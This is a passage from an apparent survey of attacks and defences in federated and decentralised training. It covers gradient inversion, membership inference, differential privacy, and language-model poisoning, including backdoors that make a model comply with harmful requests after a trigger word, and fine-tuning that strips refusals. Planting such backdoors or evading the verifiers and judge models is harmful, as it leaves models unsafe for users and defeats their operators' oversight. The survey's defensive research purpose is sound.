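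The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. Geiping and colleagues took 100 steps at a rate of 0.0001, which together move the weights only about as far as one step at 0.01. The gradient hardly changes over that distance, so the sum of the gradients points in nearly the same direction as a single gradient, and their attack uses only the direction. At a rate of 0.1, five steps were enough to make the attack fail.

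Knowing the client's training settings helped the attacker surprisingly little. In one of Du and colleagues' comparisons, the client trained on six small batches before sending its update. Both attacks failed, and the LPIPS score was slightly worse when the attacker knew the batch size and other settings (0.146) than when it didn't (0.140).

A network's design also affects how much its gradients reveal. Skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers, help a deep network train but also make its gradients more informative to an attacker. Cutting any one of them in a ResNet made reconstruction much worse. An attacker may also get better results by using only part of the gradient. In GoogLeNet, an image network built from blocks of parallel filters, the gradient of the first block alone gave a better score (0.088) than the full gradient (0.205). That block holds only 2.27 per cent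 of the weights, but its gradient is easier to match.

Many published attacks also rely on information beyond the gradient. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) restricts the search to pictures that a generative model trained on similar data could produce. It also shows that a server can learn such a model from the gradients it receives over many rounds. Du and colleagues found that the method works much less well when the client's pictures differ from those used to train the generator. Even good reconstructions lacked detail, and one showed the outline of a clock but not the time. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026), the attacker knows a subspace related to the inputs of each fully connected layer, which improved reconstruction substantially in some settings.

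Some attacks require the averages and variances that a batch-normalisation layer calculates from the client's data. Du and colleagues point out that clients usually don't have to send these statistics. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) found earlier attacks impractical when clients update the statistics during training, but introduced one that works in that case.

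Du and colleagues conclude that even simple processing of the gradients is an adequate defence. Rounding each value to two bits stopped the attacks they tried and reduced accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points in one experiment. Their conclusion may be too strong, because attackers can design a new attack that accounts for the rounding. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on auxiliary data to turn processed gradients back into examples. This attack broke existing compression-based defences for both images and text.

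### Why text can leak exactly

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can test each token on the list instead of searching through every possible value. *DAGER* (2024) does this to recover whole batches of text exactly.

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers. An attention layer multiplies the embeddings Z by a matrix of weights to get values Q, and the gradient for those weights is

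Zᵀ · (gradient for Q)

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, these sums span only part of the d-dimensional space, and the embedding of a token not in the batch will almost certainly lie outside that part.

Suppose d is 3 and a client's text has two tokens, "cat" with embedding (1, 0, 1) and "sat" with (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of the two, the third number equals the first plus the second. The attacker sees this pattern in the gradient and checks every token in the vocabulary against it. "Cat" and "sat" pass, but "dog", with embedding (1, 1, 0), fails because 1 + 1 is not 0.

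The attacker still has to put the recovered tokens in order, and uses the gradient of the second attention layer to do so. In a decoder, the type of model that predicts the next word, the values at each position depend only on the token there and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore build a sentence from left to right, trying each recovered token and keeping those that fit the gradient.

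These are the percentages of tokens recovered from film reviews, measured by ROUGE-1, which counts matching tokens regardless of order:

| Model | d | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| LLaMa-2, 7 billion weights | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The attack on GPT-2 fails once the number of tokens in the batch reaches about d. A larger model has a larger d, so it leaks more. Encoders are harder to attack because every position depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker can't build the text one token at a time. With a batch of eight reviews, the attack recovered all the tokens from GPT-2 but only 37 per cent from BERT, an encoder.

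Local training protects text much less than images. A GPT-2 client that makes ten passes over 16 reviews, using four reviews per step, takes 40 steps before it sends its update. *DAGER* still recovered 95 per cent of the tokens from such an update. Each step's gradient is a sum of nearly the same embeddings, so adding up the steps leaves the pattern largely intact. At five times the learning rate, recovery fell to 84 per cent.

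Du and colleagues doubt that such attacks threaten large language models, partly because GPT-3's training used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens. But the threat depends on how many tokens each update is computed from. If 800 clients split such a batch equally, each would have 4,000 tokens, just under LLaMa-2's context limit.

Noise defeats *DAGER*'s exact test, but not every attack on text. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, look for embeddings that lie close to the right subspace instead of requiring them to lie in it. They attacked Gemma 3, a decoder with 4 billion weights, using sequences of 16 tokens:

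| Noise added to each gradient value | *DAGER*, 1 sequence | *TIGER*, 1 sequence | *TIGER*, 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

In a separate test, the model's accuracy stayed about the same until the noise exceeded 0.01, so an operator could add more noise than the table shows. The scores near 20 may not mean much, because an older attack that largely failed on encoders still scored between 10 and 23.

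### What each attacker can see

These attacks need different kinds of access to the system. An eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection sees the weights sent to one client and the update it sends back, which is enough for all the passive attacks above. Encrypting the connection prevents this eavesdropping, but the server can still read the updates it decrypts.

An attacking client sees only the shared model after each round. In FedSGD, if it knows n/η, the same number a backdoor attacker needs for model replacement, it can work out the sum of all updates from the change in the weights and subtract its own. With two clients, this gives the other client's gradient exactly. With ten, it gives the sum of nine gradients, so the attacker faces a batch nine times as large. Peer-to-peer training removes this protection because, as Zhu and colleagues note, any participant can attack its neighbours'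 gradients directly.

An attacker who has broken into a client's device can read the gradient for each training example before the client averages them, so it doesn't have to separate the examples in a batch. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes between this kind of leakage and leakage from the client's complete update. However, an attacker with this access could often copy the data directly.

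A server that alters the model can make the client's gradients reveal more. Geiping and colleagues suggest placing a fully connected layer at the front of the network, so that the server can recover the input exactly by dividing the layer's gradients. A less obvious method is to swap two classes in the last layer of a trained model. The model then gives confident wrong answers for those classes, which makes their gradients large and easier to invert.

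Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi mainly alter the biases of the first layer so that the right number of images activate each neuron. With batches of 256 CIFAR10 images, this raised recovery from 21.5 per cent with an unaltered model to 90.5 per cent. Recovery reached 99.9 per cent when the server also had one batch of similar images to set the biases with.

Du and colleagues consider altered models an unrealistic threat because clients could easily detect them. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the weights before local training and argues that malicious servers pose no serious threat once clients use it. This argument is plausible for a hospital with its own engineers, but a phone user relies on the app to perform the check, and the company that supplies the app may also run the server. The check also predates the attack on biases, so it needs to be tested separately against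 that attack.

### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, a black-box attacker submits a record, such as a patient's file, and checks the model's confidence in its answer, which tends to be higher if the record was in the training data. A white-box attacker can also calculate the gradient that the record would produce. Suppose a logistic regression model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for a training record and 0.7 for a similar new one. The gradient is the prediction error times the input, so it is about 30 times as long for the new record. In a deep network, the attacker can compare gradients layer by layer.

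*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) compared these kinds of access and extended the attack to federated learning. Its active attacker changes the weights to increase the error on the record it is testing. If another client holds the record, that client's next round of training sharply reduces the error; otherwise, the error tends to stay high.

In these experiments, white-box access helped the attacker even against models that generalised well. The server attacked more successfully than a fellow client because it saw each client's updates separately, and both were more successful when they interfered with training. The server gained most by isolating a client, so that other clients' updates no longer obscured that client's influence on the model.

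Image reconstruction works best early in training, while the gradients still vary smoothly with the input. Membership inference gets easier later, as the model fits its training data more closely, and a client that takes part in many rounds gives the attacker more updates to compare. A hospital in a small consortium is therefore exposed throughout training, while a phone that takes part once reveals much less.

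### Hiding single updates

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 3, 5 and −2. The first and second share the number 10, the first and third share 4, and the second and third share 7. They send

3 + 10 + 4 = 17

5 − 10 + 7 = 2

−2 − 4 − 7 = −13

The total is 6, the same as for the real updates, but the individual messages reveal nothing useful. Real systems use very large random numbers and need a way to handle clients that drop out.

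| Attacker | Without secure aggregation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on an unencrypted link | One client's update and the weights | A masked update and the weights |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every client's update | The sum |
| Server that alters the model | Every client's update, at weights it chose | The sum, at weights it chose |
| Fellow client | The change in the shared model | The same |

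Against an honest-but-curious server, the protection from combining clients' updates depends on the size of the combined batch. In FedSGD, four clients with 64 images each produce the same average gradient as one client with 256. By Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's figures for CIFAR10, a passive server would recover 21.5 per cent of the images from this combined gradient, compared with 99.4 per cent from a single client's gradient. A server that alters the biases would still recover at least 90 per cent, though it couldn't tell from the gradient which client an image came from. A server might also single out one client by sending the others a model in which no neuron activates. The other clients' gradients would then be zero, so the sum would equal the victim's update.

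Secure aggregation also hides the updates from the defender. A server that can access only their sum can't calculate a median or run Krum without a more elaborate protocol. Dang and colleagues therefore base the choice of defence on whether the operator trusts the server, suspects it of trying to infer private data or thinks someone may have compromised it.

### Limiting what anyone can infer

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn, whatever else it knows. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

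Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the outcome would be almost as likely without the record, while δ allows for a small chance of a larger leak. To achieve this, the system typically shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length and adds random noise in proportion to that maximum.

If δ is zero and an attacker starts out 50 per cent sure that a patient's record was in the data, seeing the result can make the attacker at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure. That is 52.5 per cent for an ε of 0.1, 73 per cent for 1 and 99.97 per cent for 8, so the strength of an operator's differential privacy cannot be judged without knowing ε. The total ε also grows with each round. By the simplest method of accounting, 100 rounds at 0.1 add up to 10, although better methods give lower totals.

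Adding noise to shared updates lowers a model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' attack still worked with Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.001, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3 to 73.3 per cent. Noise at 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 45.3 per cent. Noise that stops one attack does not necessarily provide differential privacy. Kalikman and colleagues describe their results as the first successful reconstructions under differential privacy, but the strength of any such guarantee depends on both the noise and the limit on gradient length.

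The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after collecting the updates, the noise protects the data from other clients and later users of the model, but not from the server, which has already received the original updates. If each client adds its own noise, the server receives only noisy updates, but the total noise is usually much greater for the same privacy guarantee. Secure aggregation is a compromise in which each client can add a small share of the noise and the server sees only the sum of the noisy updates.

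A privacy guarantee for single records may not hide facts about a client's dataset as a whole. A hospital with 600 patients could have strong protection for each of them and still reveal that it treats an unusual number of people with one disease. Hiding that fact requires user-level differential privacy, which protects a client's entire dataset but needs more noise.

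## Attacks on language models trained by many parties

Most of the attacks that researchers have classified by knowledge, model and effect were first tested on image classifiers, where success means lower accuracy or a wrong label. An attack on a language model can leave it as useful as before and only stop it refusing dangerous requests. Supeksala and colleagues left decentralised language models out of their attack tables in 2025 for lack of evidence. At least two groups had tested such attacks by then, and at least three further studies have appeared since. They cover three ways of dividing the work:

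| Setting | What participants share | What a participant knows | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated fine-tuning | Small additions to the weights | The whole model and its own data | Fewer refusals of harmful requests |
| Pipeline training | Activations and their gradients | Its own layers, the values passing through them, and the starting model if it is public | Worse predictions, or harmful answers after a trigger word |
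| Decentralised reinforcement learning | Generated text | The questions, the scoring rule and its own copy of the model | Attacker's content in honest models' answers, or longer answers |

The three questions still apply, but the answers differ from those for image classifiers. None of the attacks below requires the attacker to see honest participants' weight updates, although seeing them made a large difference to some attacks on robust rules. What the participants exchange matters more, because it determines whether a defender has anything to compare.

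### Federated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Sending every weight of a large language model in each round would be slow, so clients often train a low-rank adapter instead. They keep a weight matrix W fixed and learn two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

new weights = W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, 1/64 as many. An attacker saves as much computing and bandwidth as an honest client does.

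Adapters also complicate defence, because the model depends on the product of the two matrices while the server usually averages each separately. Suppose B and A are single numbers. One client sends 1 and 1, and another sends −1 and −1. Each pair would add 1 to the weight, but the averages are 0 and 0, so the combined adapter adds nothing. Krum would calculate a large distance between the two updates although they have the same effect. A limit on the length of an update is also harder to interpret, since a client that triples both numbers multiplies its effect by nine. Clients start each round from the same adapter, so honest ones will usually differ less than in this example.

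In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights across ten clients, three of them malicious. The malicious clients followed the training procedure, but their data paired harmful requests with answers that complied. Attackers could take such pairs from public safety datasets or generate them with another language model, so they didn't need to know the aggregation rule or anything about the other clients.

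The table gives results for one set of honest data and machine-written attack data. The first two columns show the percentage of responses to harmful requests that counted as safe, according to a search for typical refusal phrases and according to a classifier.

| Aggregation | Safe, by phrases | Safe, by classifier | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 82.9 | 66.2 | 4.19 |
| Mean | 43.3 | 11.4 | 4.19 |
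| Median | 48.3 | 13.7 | 3.95 |
| Krum | 50.4 | 16.7 | 4.14 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 49.0 | 12.1 | 4.14 |
| Mean, then repair by the server | 78.1 | 83.1 | 4.18 |

With mean aggregation, the attack removed most of the model's safe behaviour without changing its helpfulness score. An operator who tested only for helpfulness would not have noticed. The attack does not fit well into the usual division between targeted and untargeted attacks, because it changes the answers to a very broad class of requests but not the model's general ability.

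Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of the robust rules to the similarity between honest and malicious clients' updates. Honest clients teach the model to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer harmful ones the same way. In a test with five different datasets, the updates of honest and malicious clients did not form separate groups, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

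The small number of clients in each round may also have contributed. The server drew only three of the ten, so malicious clients were in the majority in about 18 per cent of rounds. No rule that uses only the updates can be reliable in those rounds. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which three clients can't satisfy even if only one is malicious. The overlap between the updates is therefore better evidence against these rules than the safety scores are.

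Existing defences sometimes improved scores by more than the 4 percentage points that the abstract gives as the maximum. With a different set of honest data, divide-and-conquer raised the phrase-based score from 30.6 to 45.6, still far below the 79.0 that the model reached without an attack.

The server's repair worked much better. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the combined adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers, without trying to identify the malicious clients. With examples written by another language model, 83 per cent of responses were safe, more than without an attack. The figure was 73 per cent with examples written by the attacked model itself and 34 per cent with examples from an existing dataset.

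Studies from 2026 suggest that an operator should not rely on repair alone. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines models trained by one organisation in several stages. It confirms that clean safety training can remove a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but reports that tests of one poisoned stage underestimate the danger when attackers can poison several. A server that collected its repair examples from the same clients would give the attacker a second chance to poison the model. Repair has failed to remove a backdoor planted in pipeline training.

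### Pipeline training

In pipeline training, each participant holds one stage, a group of consecutive layers. If a participant sends −6 instead of 6, the next one can't check the number because it doesn't have the sender's layers. With only one pipeline, no other machine has run the same text through those layers, so there are no other values to take a median with.

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, tested this kind of sign flip during fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights trained on web text, perplexity rose from 53 to 3,226 when the attacker interfered in 70 per cent of training steps. At 30 per cent the results were erratic, and some attacked models did better than the clean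 ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that overfitting had made the clean models worse.

One defence has each stage repeat the previous stage's calculations and compare the results. This kept perplexity low, but duplicating the calculations removes much of the benefit of sharing the work.

Dolatabadi and colleagues avoid this duplication. In their system, several workers hold copies of each stage and process different text. Krum or Bulyan can still combine the workers' weight gradients, but such rules are not enough for the activations, which vary too much from text to text. Trusted verifiers between the stages therefore keep a running average of past activations and gradients. They flag a message that differs too much from this average by any of four measures, and ban a worker after repeated violations or a single extreme one.

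The main tests used a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion weights, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Without an attack, the loss (the model's average prediction error) was 3.82.

| Attack | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations replaced by subtle noise | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
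| Gradients replaced by subtle noise | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Signs of activations flipped | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Signs of gradients flipped | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |

The subtle noise, adapted from A Little Is Enough, did far more damage when applied to activations than to gradients, although the attacker's knowledge and the malicious fraction were the same. This supports classifying attacks by the messages they corrupt. The verifiers missed the flipped gradients completely, but those attacks barely raised the loss.

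Dolatabadi and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the defence. The attacker kept a running average of the messages it saw and drifted slowly away from that average, but the verifiers still caught every malicious worker. The attacker saw only a minority of the messages that the verifiers used.

The defence was less reliable in some other tests. When workers sent out-of-date activations in a model with 1.2 billion weights, only 37.5 per cent of the workers flagged were malicious. False accusations also increased when more than 60 per cent of the attackers acted together. The defence also needs honest workers at the first and last stages, an honest majority at every other stage, and a warm-up period with no attackers. The warm-up lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps in the main tests. An open project would have to find workers it trusted for that period.

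All these attacks aim to disrupt training, so a defence counts as successful if the final loss is low. A backdoor, however, can succeed without raising the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted one in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights while the other participants were fine-tuning it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second of the model's four stages.

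The attacker downloads the public base model and, on its own machine, trains only the layers of its stage, so that the model answers harmful requests if they end with a trigger word and refuses them otherwise. It then subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get a difference D. During the shared training, it adds a tenth of D to its stage every 25 steps until it has added all of D.

The validation loss hardly changed. With the trigger, the model answered 94 per cent of harmful requests, compared with about 20 per cent for a model fine-tuned without an attack. Further safety training reduced the attack success rate only to about 60 per cent. When the attacker instead added all of D at the start, the backdoor was easier to notice and safety training erased it.

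This attacker would count as grey-box in most schemes, since at a middle stage it sees neither the text nor the model's final output and never has the other stages' current weights. But it knows the base model and which layers it holds, which was enough for the attack to work. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes collaborative training in which no participant ever obtains the full set of weights. This makes the finished model harder to steal, but would not stop an attack prepared on a public base model. If the participants were training a new model from scratch, however, the attacker would have no trained base model on which to prepare D.

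The attack also benefits because no other worker holds a copy of the malicious stage. If eight workers held copies and averaged their weights, one worker's addition of 0.1·D would shrink to 0.0125·D. The attacker could compensate by sending eight times as much, but a robust aggregation rule might then reject it. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this arrangement or larger models, and they leave defences during training to future work.

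### Decentralised reinforcement learning

A language model can also learn by writing answers and receiving rewards for good ones. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer's reward r is then compared with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 3 of 12 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Then the mean reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73. If a correct answer contains an irrelevant sentence, training reinforces that sentence as strongly as the rest of the answer, because the reward depends only on the format and the final result.

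Participants can write answers separately, exchange them as text and use them to update their own models. Text takes far less bandwidth than gradients, but it lets one participant insert text directly into everyone's training data. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested four attacks on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights, with one participant in four malicious.

| Attacker's answers | Effect on honest models | Word-probability check | Judge model |
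|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a fixed phrase added | Phrase in almost all answers within 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Contain the false step 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Worked only after about 50 iterations |
| Programs that load the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Correct but needlessly long | Answers more than twice as long | Failed | Failed |

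The attacker needs to know the correct results, because a poisoned answer must earn a reward, but it doesn't need to see anyone else's answers. When Blagoev and colleagues withheld the results, the attacker generated several solutions and used the most common one. Both attacks they tested this way still worked.

The effect of the malicious fraction depended on how participants divided the questions. When everyone answered the same questions, the attacker's answers competed with honest ones, and the attack failed at very low malicious fractions. When each participant chose its own questions and wrote the whole group of answers, the attacker also controlled μ and σ, and reducing the malicious fraction barely weakened the attack.

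Suppose such an attacker writes G answers to a question, makes a share p of them correct but poisoned, and fills the rest with nonsense. The advantages of the poisoned answers add up to

G · √(p(1 − p))

This total is greatest when p is one half. With 12 answers it is then 6, and it is still 4.8 when only a fifth of them are poisoned. If all 12 were correct, their rewards would be equal and none would have an advantage, so an attacker does best to submit some deliberately bad answers. Blagoev and colleagues also find that one half is the best share.

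Robust aggregation has no direct equivalent here because a set of essays has no median. A server could discard answers with unusual rewards, but early in training these include the few correct answers the model needs to learn from.

The word-probability check requires every participant to have the same model. Each honest participant runs an incoming answer through its own copy and rejects it if any token is not among the 50 most likely at its position. The false sum passed because 5 is apparently a possible, if unlikely, continuation of "2 + 2 =" under the model. The long answers passed because the model had generated them. The attacker had prompted it 80 times and submitted the longest answer with the highest reward.

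The judge was a separate model with 14 billion weights that checked for errors and suspicious content. In a test on ready-made answers, it accepted fewer than 4 per cent of the poisoned ones but rejected a quarter of the good ones. Larger judges were not always better. One with 32 billion weights accepted 37 per cent of the answers containing the added phrase, often because it didn't treat the phrase as irrelevant. None of the attackers wrote text designed to deceive the judge, so these results probably overstate how well it would work against a determined attacker.

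Another approach is to check how a participant produced its answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on answers from untrusted machines. Each machine had to commit to a record of its calculations. Validators could audit this record up to 100 times faster than the machine had generated the answers, and could save more time by checking a random sample. The project rewarded honest machines and penalized dishonest ones.

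Such an audit is well suited to catching a machine that skips the work or uses a different model. It would not by itself stop the long-answer attack, in which the attacker generates answers with the right model and only selects which one to submit. Blagoev and colleagues point out that anyone can regenerate an answer and compare it if all models are identical, the arithmetic is exactly reproducible and the random seed is public. The operator would also have to assign the seed, since an attacker free to choose it could try 80 seeds and keep the one that produced the answer it wanted.

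### Open training runs in 2026

Slow connections have limited internet-wide training as much as security has. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, training a model with 671 billion weights by simply exchanging full gradients over such connections would take 5,000 years. Projects now send much less data, and their runs have grown quickly:

| Run | Weights | Training text | Who could take part |
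|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | No untrusted participants |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On that test, the open run had caught up with a model from 2023, but not with the leading models of 2026.

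Orion-100B is larger but was trained on only a thousandth as much text. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as a two-day demonstration of pipeline training across 48 rented processors. The same project had opened a 15-billion-weight pipeline to the public in June 2025, and it "fell over almost immediately" from overload and attacks. Cruz gives no details of the attacks, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Still, this is a rare report of attackers disrupting a live training system in a field that relies almost entirely on laboratory experiments. Opening the new system to untrusted participants is a goal for later runs.

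In Covenant-72B, every participant trained a full copy of the model, so a validator could test each update separately. For a sample of the updates, it applied each one to the model and measured whether the loss on a small amount of text went down. Participants were assigned different text to train on, and an update that helped more on random text than on the participant's assigned text received a negative score. This discouraged participants from copying one another's updates. The validator used these results, along with quicker checks on every participant, to choose which updates to include in each round. The system also rescaled updates relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate the average by sending a very large one.

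This resembles the loss-based filter that Fang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, with a ranking that carries over from round to round. It may suit compressed updates better than a median would, because participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.6 per cent. Unless most of them chose the same positions, more than half would send nothing for a typical weight, and the median would be zero.

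Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor hardly changed the loss, so a test based on loss may still accept one like it, although they planted theirs through a pipeline stage rather than an update to the whole model. To find such a backdoor, the validator would also need to test for harmful behaviour, without knowing the trigger.

Cheaper hardware lets more honest people take part in training, but it also lowers the price of adding fake participants. Cruz estimates that a machine powerful enough for Covenant-72B costs about $50 an hour, while a single processor in Orion-100B costs as little as $1.25. An attacker would therefore pay about $1,200 a day for each place in the first system and as little as $30 in the second.

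## How effect is measured and whether results can be compared

The price of joining an open training run means little without a measure of the damage an attacker can do after joining. Researchers report that damage as lost accuracy, attack success rates, surviving rounds, decibels or error rates, which cannot be converted into one another. Even on a single measure, the ranking of two attacks can change with the dataset or the training algorithm.

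### What an attack can damage

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks first by the attacker's objective, which may be loss of availability, integrity or privacy. This order is practical because the objective determines what to measure. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of poisoning attacks starts instead with the point of attack, which may be the data, the updates or both. They note that attacks on updates are mostly meant to ruin the whole model, while the other two kinds mostly target particular inputs.

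A classification by effect should use the measured result rather than the attacker's objective, because an attack may have a different effect from the one intended. Model replacement is meant to plant a hidden backdoor, but in one of Zhang and colleagues' settings, with non-IID digits, it reduced the model's average accuracy from 91.4 to 53.2 per cent. Its aim makes it an attack on integrity, but an operator would see a model that had stopped working.

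Durability, concealment and cost also belong to the effect, since a backdoor that disappears before the model's release harms nobody.

| Effect | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of availability | Drop in accuracy | Classes or clients that lose far more than the average |
| Targeted loss of integrity | Attack success rate, beside clean accuracy | Whether the backdoor lasts |
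| Loss of privacy | Reconstruction quality; true positives at a low false positive rate | The few people whose records leak completely |
| Durability | Rounds a backdoor survives | What happens after the success rate crosses the threshold |
| Concealment | Clean accuracy; share of malicious clients a detector misses | Defences the experimenters didn't try |
| Cost | Clients, rounds and computing time | The price of getting access |

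### Accuracy and attack success

A fall in a model's accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent after an attack can be reported as a drop of 10 percentage points, a loss of 11 per cent of the original accuracy, or a doubling of errors. If there are ten classes, guessing would score 10 per cent, so the model has lost 10 of the 80 points it gained by training. With two classes, guessing would score 50 per cent, so it has lost 10 of 40 points. The starting accuracy should come from a model trained with the same defence but no attack. Otherwise, any accuracy lost because of the defence will be counted as damage by the attacker.

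Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on some classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the CIFAR10 training pictures from every class but one and trained a classifier with the trimmed mean. Its overall accuracy was 68 per cent, close to the 70.8 per cent it reached with all the pictures. But accuracy was 86.2 per cent on the large class and about 48 per cent on the other nine, so the class average was 52 per cent. Under the Fang attack, overall accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent under the same attack on the balanced data. The class average had fallen to 27 per cent, but an operator who saw only these overall figures might conclude that the imbalance had made the model more robust.

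The same applies to clients. In a test on handwriting from 300 people, an attack reduced the shared model's accuracy from 82 to 66 per cent, and accuracy for most individual clients ended up below 66 per cent.

The attack success rate for a backdoor depends on whether the test inputs include the attacker's target class. Suppose a test set has 100 pictures in each of ten classes, and the attacker wants every picture with the trigger to be labelled "bird". A perfect model with no backdoor labels the 100 real birds as birds, so counting all 1,000 pictures gives the attacker a success rate of 10 per cent. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the distributed backdoor attack, excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. If a model then labels 450 of the remaining 900 pictures "bird", the rate is 50 per cent. Including the real birds, all labelled correctly, would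 raise it to 55 per cent.

The success rate also needs clean accuracy beside it. A model that answers "bird" to everything has a success rate of 100 per cent and is useless. Zhang and colleagues combine the two figures into one score:

(accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + attack success rate

If accuracy without an attack is 100 per cent, the model that always answers "bird" scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. A model that keeps its full accuracy and mislabels 10 per cent of triggered pictures also scores 1.1. An operator would discard the first model as useless but might release the second, so reporting the two figures separately is more informative.

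### How long a backdoor lasts

Xie, Huang and colleagues used handwritten digits to compare their attack, which splits a trigger among several malicious clients, with a centralised one. In the distributed attack, four clients sent scaled-up updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, each with its own piece of the trigger. In the centralised attack, one client sent a scaled-up update with the complete trigger in round 18. Both attacks had high success rates immediately after round 18, but fifty rounds later the rate was 89 per cent for the distributed attack and 21 per cent for the centralised one. Testing only in round 18 would have missed most of this difference.

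The two attacks altered nearly the same number of pixels, but the distributed one used four scaled-up updates and the centralised one used only one. The experiment shows that the distributed attack as a whole lasted longer, but it doesn't separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of poisoning four times.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, a paper by a different group from the benchmark's, turned durability into a number. They count rounds from the attacker's departure and define a backdoor's lifespan as

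lifespan = max { t : success rate in round t > κ }

with the threshold κ set at 50 per cent. In words, they describe it as the first round in which the rate drops below the threshold, which isn't quite the same thing. If the rate goes 80, 60, 45, 55, 40, the description gives a lifespan of 3 and the formula gives 4. Real backdoors can recover in this way. Xie, Huang and colleagues saw the centralised backdoor on CIFAR10 weaken and then slowly strengthen again.

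Backdoors fade because honest clients keep changing the weights that hold them. A Neurotoxin attacker sets aside the weights that changed most in the shared model's previous round and trains the backdoor into the rest. If four weights changed by 5, 0.1, −3 and 0.2, an attacker who set aside the half that changed most would alter only the second and fourth. Setting aside too many weights makes the backdoor harder to learn, so the method works best when the share set aside is small.

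Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested this mainly on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments. The attacker wanted the model to insult groups of people when completing phrases about them. One client was malicious in each attacked round, and the server limited the length of updates.

| Test | Lifespan of ordinary backdoor | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger, 80 attacked rounds | 78 | 123 |
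| Two-word trigger, 80 attacked rounds | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger, 80 attacked rounds | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, 40 attacked rounds | 17 | 70 |
| The same, with noise added by the server | 13 | 41 |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10, 150 attacked rounds | 56 | 154 |

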